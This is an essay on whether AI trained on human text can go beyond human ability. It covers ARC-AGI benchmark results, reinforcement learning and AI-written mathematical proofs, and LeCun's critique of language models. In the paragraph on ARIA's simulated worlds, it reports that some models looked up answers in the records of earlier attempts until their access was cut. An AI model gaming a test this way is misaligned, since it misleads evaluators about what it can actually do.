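A vintage model that strong will be hard to build because the amount of old text is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English, while Einstein and many of the physicists whose work he built on published in German.

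According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objects that the test describes superintelligence, since Einstein was a rare exception among humans. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, so failing it couldn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, if that means the ability to do most people's cognitive work. Passing would be much more informative, as long as nobody found that later text had leaked into the training data.

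Researchers can test stronger models only by blocking recall in some other way. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made modern models unlearn a well-known algorithm and then asked them to work it out again. The models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms, and those they recovered tended to be simple. Traces of the algorithm may survive unlearning, so Zhao and colleagues treat the models' success rate as an approximate upper limit on their ability to reinvent algorithms. But unlearning could also damage related knowledge that the models need, as fine-tuning did to the orbit network, which would make the rate too low.

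Invented worlds avoid both problems. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on earth, in which a model could run experiments for up to 24 hours. In the best of three attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology or genetics worlds. Scores had risen sharply in the six months before the test. In early runs, some models searched the records of previous attempts for the answers, until ARIA cut off their access.

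## ARC puzzles: a test of learning new tasks

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and he built a test to go with that definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complains that AI researchers usually compare machines with people by their skill at one task, such as a board game. A developer can give a system any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data, so a high score is little evidence of how the system would cope with a different task. If a program trained on a hundred million games of chess ties with a child who has played fifty, they are equally good at chess, but the child learned far more from each game.

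Chollet also gives a formula. For one task and one course of training, the core of it is

GD / (P + E)

All three terms are defined relative to the shortest program that solves the task. P, the priors, is the share of that program the system had before training. E, the experience, is the relevant information it took in during training, on the same scale. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is roughly the share that the training examples alone don't supply. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. A system that needed experience of 0.15 scores 2, while one that needed 0.9 scores 0.5. A system's intelligence is its average score over many tasks.

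Nobody can compute these numbers, because no program can find the shortest program for every task. Chollet therefore designed a practical test in which all solvers need only similar basic knowledge and see the same few examples.

### What a puzzle looks like

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output.

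In one made-up puzzle, each input has several grey shapes on a black background, and the output shows the largest shape in red and the others in blue. In the first two pairs the largest shape is also the leftmost, so "colour the leftmost shape red" fits just as well. In the third pair the largest shape is on the right, so only the size rule fits all three. The solver then gets a new input and must produce the whole output with every cell correct. ARC uses ten colours, so a 10 × 10 output has 10^100 possible answers, and random guessing has almost no chance of success.

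The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as what an object is, how to count and simple geometry. The test puzzles are secret and use different rules from the published ones, so a solver can't look up the answers.

### Scores on the first two versions

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Language models were far larger by then, so more next-token prediction had barely helped. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2024). The cost per puzzle later fell from about $4,500 to $12, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches.

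ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles are still easy for people but often combine several rules, and o3 scored only about 3%. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual contest in which programs have limited computing power and no internet access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

Top scores on both versions are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for its main prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% using open models, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

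### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player is never given instructions or told the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to press buttons, see what changes, and work out the rules and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. If a person completes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count more, and *Schema* (2026) gives the weights as 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a model that completes only the first level, using twice as many actions as a person, scores 0.25/21, or 1.2%. A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean a model solved 1% of the games.

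People solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. A test with Duke University gave an example of skill that came from human engineering. With software hand-built for one known game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

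ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for the causes of such failures in the models' written reasoning. Sometimes a model identified what one action did but didn't infer a general rule from it. Sometimes it mistook the game for a familiar one from its training data, as one would expect from a system that only copies human skills.

Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

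| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The columns differ in what a model can remember. In the standard setup, the model loses its reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it wrote. With a "provider adapter", it keeps its reasoning, and software condenses older material when the record gets long. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain as a tripling, but the rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the two comparisons probably use different sets of games.

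Many researchers objected that Astra's top score relied on OpenAI's proprietary software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with humans. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, and it tests whether a model can select what is worth writing down.

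The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. At the benchmark's launch, The Decoder described a tougher baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. If the scores now use the median too, the change explains only a small part of the rise since March. For example, if the median player needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, a low score would rise by a factor of 2.25, far too little to take it from 0.4% to 99.9%.

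People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human players received $115 for a session of about nine games and $5 for each game they completed, or about $18 per game.

### What changed, and how much of it is prediction

Solvers of ARC puzzles can check a proposed rule against the example pairs before they answer, so trying many rules helps. If a model finds the right rule in 1% of its attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 300 attempts, and checking against the examples eliminates most of the wrong rules. The company Poetiq built a system like this around existing language models in 2025. According to The Decoder, the system runs the code that a model writes for a puzzle, fixes the errors and combines several independent runs. The model's predictions supply candidates and the checks select among them, which is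 the same division between predicting and choosing as in the ideal agent AIXI.

Models like o3 do much of their searching within their written reasoning, and reinforcement learning trained them to do it well. Developers have also trained models on similar puzzles. OpenAI, for example, trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set. ARC Prize allows this, though under Chollet's definition it adds to the system's experience.

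Some systems solve a fair number of puzzles without learning from human text. CompressARC, described in a paper ARC Prize lists from its 2025 contest, starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and looks for the most compact description of that puzzle's grids. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 34% of the training puzzles. In 2026, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). CompressARC's method is still close to prediction in Solomonoff's sense, since it prefers short explanations that fit the data.

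Skill at the static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the interactive games. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which are static, but 2.55% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same tests. These models probably gained some of their puzzle skill from training on puzzles.

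Astra did well in the games without long deliberation, scoring 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none". A good record of the game helped. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a path-finder for a maze with guards, then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen.

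This is also prediction, but of the consequences of the system's own actions, in games that its training text hadn't described, so it can't have copied the rules. The general skill of finding rules may well have come from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, and OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown. The four years of scores near zero are good evidence that training on next-token prediction and then answering immediately wasn't enough. They don't show that prediction contributed little to the later systems, all of which started from a pretrained network.

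### Chollet's reading and the critics'

Chollet never treated passing an ARC test as proof of general intelligence. After o3's result, he wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of adapting to the unfamiliar, and that passing it shows a system has some of this ability but reveals little about how much. In late 2025, he still held, in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". After Astra, he wrote that progress on ARC-AGI-3 had been about twice as fast as he had expected, in a post quoted in a forum discussion involving intenex.

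ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, however, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI.

Gary Marcus agrees with ARC Prize on this. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the model a genuine advance. He feels vindicated, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Astra's notes only partly vindicate him. They support his view that such models are useful, but Astra devised the notation as it played, which counts against the idea that people have to design the symbols in.

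Other critics doubt the test itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a solver that outputs the right grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems. Inkling's scores suggest that the first objection was right about some models, but it is harder to apply to Astra, which did well on both the puzzles and the games.

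### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who argued in 2023 that a good enough predictor could surpass the people it learned from, was more doubtful in November 2025. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, working through every contest problem and memorising the techniques, with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect all the contest problems they can find for training and then generate more.

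The first scores on ARC-AGI-3, four months later, fitted this description well. Astra's don't, at least on the surface, since it learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as a typical person. But Chollet's formula also counts any relevant practice before the test as experience. In February 2026, Chollet predicted that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark directly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra had played, so it may have practised so much that few games were still new to it. The human players also brought a lifetime of experience, some of it with video games.

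One could instead look at models' scores on the day a new version comes out, before anyone can train for it. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both started with scores in the low single digits or below, which supports Sutskever's view. However, ARC Prize designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low scores at launch partly result from how it chooses tasks. This choice has less effect on how long models take to catch up, which was a little over a year for ARC-AGI-2 and six months for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

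## Mathematics: from predicting human text to new proofs

DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, was the first famous program to learn by predicting human experts and then beat them. DeepMind trained a network to predict the next move in expert games, then improved it with reinforcement learning by having it play against itself. It also added a search program that looked ahead from each position. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

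The next version, AlphaGo Zero, did not train on human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it started from random moves and the rules. In each position its network suggested moves, and a search of 1,600 simulations usually found a better one. The network then trained to predict the move the search had chosen and the eventual winner. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to predict. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learned by prediction, but its training targets came from its own search and games instead of human play.

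After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. Its top choice matched the move of a professional player 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was the better player within 24 hours. A larger version, trained for 40 days, matched professionals 51.3% of the time. It reached a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. (A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.)

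Programs trained on human data could still surpass human players, though. AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-built features, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Much of the programs' strength also came from search. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of only 3,055.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He said people have a model of the world, but a system can mimic them without having one. He also argued that language models have no goal. He didn't count predicting the next token as one, because the prediction doesn't affect which token comes. Without a goal, he said, "there's no right thing to say", so a model can't learn from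 experience that it was wrong.

His claim about what models predict is too strong, since some text, such as the doctors' notes on a new disease, records what happened. He is right that next-token prediction has no standard of success apart from matching the text, but next-token prediction is only one stage of training.

Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right and trial and reward can build on those. Sutton rejected this, saying that a first guess has to be a guess at the truth and that the prediction stage contains no definition of truth. He added that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it and lost to methods that learn from experience. AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master is an example.

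Patel's case is stronger in mathematics than in Go. Every game of Go has a winner, so a program can learn even from random play, but random text almost never contains a proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of typing a particular 100-token proof at random is 1 in 10^500, and the existence of many correct proofs hardly improves the odds. If a model trained on human text finds a proof once in 200 attempts, a checker can reward that success. The checker supplies the standard of truth that Sutton found missing, so its absence from the first stage of training doesn't matter.

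Sutton made an exception for mathematics. He said that working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning, and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But in his view, a system in the physical world has to learn from experience what its actions lead to. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence against his wider position.

Sutton also objected that language models don't learn from surprises once they are in use. Patel replied that a model working on a problem often notices that its approach has failed and tries another. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can keep learning even if the language model inside it doesn't change.

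### From base model to prover

To train a model on mathematics, developers give it a problem and have it write several attempts. A program then checks each one. It may compare the final answer with the known answer, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less probable, without anyone showing the model a correct solution.

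In GRPO, a common version of this method, the weight of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt according to that weight.

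If all eight attempts fail, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most with problems just beyond a model's ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in eight tries less than 1% of the time.

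### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more often. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved clearly more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved as many and then more. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

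An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of problems A and B 2% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to zero on B. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training. The one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

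When a model gets many attempts at each problem, lucky guesses could inflate its score. The answers in AIME, an American school competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, so most of its successes there were probably not lucky guesses.

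If training only sharpens what the base model already does, better sampling should have the same effect without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which favours whole solutions to which the base model assigns a high probability. Suppose a model can begin a solution in one of two ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same solution. The second has a probability of 60% and leads to two different solutions, each with a probability of 30%. Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities one token at a time. If it raises each one to the fourth power, the model chooses the second beginning 84% of the time. Power sampling applies the fourth power to whole solutions, so the model chooses the first beginning 61% of the time.

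Computing this exactly would mean listing every possible solution. Karan and Du instead have the model write a draft, pick a random point, rewrite everything after it, and keep the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are. The method uses no checker. On 500 competition problems, one base model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling, and its reinforcement-trained version scored 78.5%. Power sampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster. On programming problems, power sampling beat the reinforcement-trained model by 57.3% to 53.7%, but that model's reinforcement learning had covered only mathematics.

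Later work partly contradicts this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the same 500 problems. Part of the disagreement comes from the paper's baseline, sampling at a fairly low temperature, which already captures much of the benefit. On 120 harder problems from AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. More of its answers got stuck in repetition, which a model can assign high probability to even when it is useless.

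To find which tokens produced the gain, Zhang and colleagues also had a base model write the solutions, replacing its next token only where the trained model preferred a different one. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. Training seems to have taught the model when to check its work, which is harder to copy than the habit of checking.

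The table shows the percentage of AIME problems each system solved within a given number of attempts.

| System | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens replaced | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 attempts, as in the 2025 study. The mixed system's lead is statistically significant over the trained model, but not quite over the base model. Some of the trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its score suggests, because the model lost variety as it gained accuracy.

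Two other studies support the idea that training mostly brings out existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model solved only after brief training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for factual questions, where training made facts easier to recall but mostly didn't add new ones.

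### Evidence for new abilities

The objection that the base model could already solve a problem is weaker when the solution is long. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it would need about five billion attempts to expect one success. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model succeeds 13% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that reliable steps amount to a new capability even if the model learned no new step. The argument applies to long proofs, but tests that allow 256 attempts at school competition problems are unlikely to show the effect.

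*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case. The researchers turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language and made new puzzles in it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, because the model never succeeded and so was never rewarded. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, for about 100 training steps, before switching to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its score rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Training had therefore done more than make the model's common answers more frequent. The trained models were still weak on puzzles that needed an unconventional kind of solution.

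A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a small model to combine numbers to reach a target, but left one pattern of calculation, A/B + C, and its longer variants out of the training puzzles. The base model could write such calculations but hardly ever did so where they solved the puzzle. After training on the other patterns, it used the missing ones correctly.

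Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average. They then ran three rounds in which the model studied a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit before doing reinforcement learning. This raised the share by 9.8 points over the base model. Studying the solutions meant learning to predict the next token of better text, so in this experiment the model learned new methods through prediction and came to use them reliably through reinforcement learning.

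The two groups of results are compatible. A pass-or-fail reward can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) mentions a proof that such methods can make no progress if the model never produces a correct answer. Partial credit, worked examples and easier practice problems extend the range of behaviour the model sometimes shows. The sceptical experiments mostly used small models and brief training on one kind of problem, so they show what simple recipes add but don't establish the limit of what reinforcement learning can add.

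### Results in research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before.

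Unlike benchmark questions, open problems have no known answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check.

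On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, of a conjecture from the late 1970s called VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand operations, and the new theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut as tables grow. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both proofs have versions for Lean. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the theorem the most important result in his field so far this year.

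In the same month, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space of two or more dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space. The paper constructs a transformation for which it doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

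### Grinding, connecting and constructing

In June 2026, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, talked with Patel about the kinds of discoveries AI could make (*Grant Sanderson*). AGI Friday summarizes his view as three ways a system can solve an open problem: produce an enormous proof that works but explains little, connect the problem to an idea from another field, or build a new theory for it.

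Sanderson's example of brute force is geometry at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a program solved the 2024 problem in 19 seconds. As an example of connecting fields, AGI Friday mentions the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture about it with an idea from a different area of mathematics. A model that knows every field well should be good at finding such connections, and it learned those fields by predicting a wide range of text.

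Proving Fermat's Last Theorem took much more. Mathematicians spent centuries developing the theory of elliptic curves, and also developed a separate theory of modular forms, before anyone could ask how the two were related. Sanderson calls this building new mountains, and expects that a system that could do it would also transform other kinds of work.

The Tier 4 scores show skill at solving problems that people had designed to be solvable. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts probably apply known methods where nobody had tried them, or connect different fields, since a single prompt was usually enough. The invariant subspace paper is too short to be grinding in Sanderson's sense. It constructs an object rather than developing a theory, and a clever combination of known techniques could produce such an object.

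VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis are harder to classify. A computer check establishes that a proof is right, but not whether its ideas are new. In June, Sanderson could imagine a proof of the Riemann hypothesis of either kind. The mathematician Hugh Montgomery had found a formula for the spacing of the points that the hypothesis is about, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised it from the study of atomic nuclei. A proof that developed this link would count as a connection, while one that needed a new theory would count as a mountain.

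It may also take decades to tell which kind a proof is. Sanderson gave Patel the example of Évariste Galois, whose work on equations of the fifth degree led to group theory, now a basic tool in mathematics and physics. The academy rejected his papers, and mathematicians needed about a century to settle on the theory. Reinforcement learning works best when a reward arrives within minutes, so it is hard to train a model to propose definitions like his. People posed all the problems that these systems are famous for solving. Sanderson expects evidence that a model can do this kind of work to come from mathematicians who find it useful for deciding what to study.

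### What this does to the human ceiling

These proofs refute the claim of a human ceiling if it means that a system trained on human text can't find anything people haven't found. A defender could reply that the claim was only about prediction, and that training with rewards produced whatever went beyond human skill.

That reply conflicts with the evidence sceptics usually cite. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, then the base model already had some chance of producing these proofs, and prediction alone had gone further than any human author. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the ceiling may hold for base models, but we can infer little from it about the systems companies build. Sceptics can still object that the base model's chance may have been so small that it hardly counts as an ability, since random typing also has some chance of producing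 a proof. How much prediction contributed therefore depends on how often the base model would have found the proofs.

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can measure this, because the companies haven't published how much reinforcement learning their provers had, which problems they practised on, or how often a proof checker judged their attempts. A single prompt can also trigger many attempts that outsiders don't see. The most useful missing experiment is to give the base models behind these systems the same problems, the same computing budget, and a proof checker to select among their answers.

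## Predicting video and the physical world

Yann LeCun agrees that machines can learn a great deal by prediction, but he thinks text is the wrong thing to predict. He spent more than ten years trying to teach machines to predict video, and was surprised that predicting text worked so much better. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars is counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He grants that these models are useful and contain more facts than any person knows, but he thinks they still can't plan because they have never learned how the physical world works.

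### Why video is harder to predict than text

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible versions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that a probability distribution over all possible frames is mathematically intractable.

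Language models can predict text one token at a time, even though a text of 1,000 tokens can take about 10^5,000 forms. The number of possible videos is therefore little evidence, by itself, that video can't be predicted. Researchers have tried the same method with video by cutting frames into small squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun says this doesn't work well, because the earlier frames don't determine most of the details. In a film of a park, for instance, no model could predict how each leaf will turn in the wind.

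A network trained to output a single picture with the smallest squared error learns to output the average of the possible futures, so a ball that may roll left or right becomes a faint smear on both sides. Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture step by step, avoid the smear by generating one possible future, but they still have to learn details such as how leaves look. If each frame contains 10,000 bits of unpredictable detail about leaves and 1 bit about the ball, learning to predict the ball perfectly lowers the loss by only about 0.01%.

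Solomonoff's perfect predictor would learn about the ball anyway. LeCun's objection is about real networks, which have limited capacity and tend to use it on whatever contributes most to the loss.

### The four-year-old's data

LeCun also compares how much data language models and children take in. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes. From this data the child has learned that things fall and that hidden objects still exist. By contrast, LeCun complained in a debate reported by The Decoder that no robot can clear a dinner table.

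The gap used to be much larger. In slides from March, LeCun (2024) estimated that the nerves carried 20 megabytes a second and that the model was trained on 20 terabytes of text, so the child had received more than fifty times as much data. With the newer figures, the child has received about twice as much, which is too small a difference to support the argument much.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. A quiet room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, so most of the 115 terabytes repeats. People blind from birth receive almost none of this data, but they can touch, hear and move, and they grow up with ordinary intelligence. Nvidia's video generator Cosmos trained on 20 million hours of video, over a thousand times a four-year-old's waking life, yet it does badly at picking up a cup. So a shortage of visual data can't be the main explanation. A more plausible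 one is that children see the results of their own actions, which is close to what Richard Sutton says about learning from experience.

### Do errors compound?

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. After n tokens, the chance that the answer is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

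| Error chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun's slide, which says the accumulation of errors as a model generates text is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Training can reduce the probability of an error at each token but can't make it zero.

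The algebra is right. It assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*).

Independence matters a lot. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and has a 2% chance of error per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, as in the first row of the table, but it solves about 50% of the problems that need 1,000 tokens, not 0.004%. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

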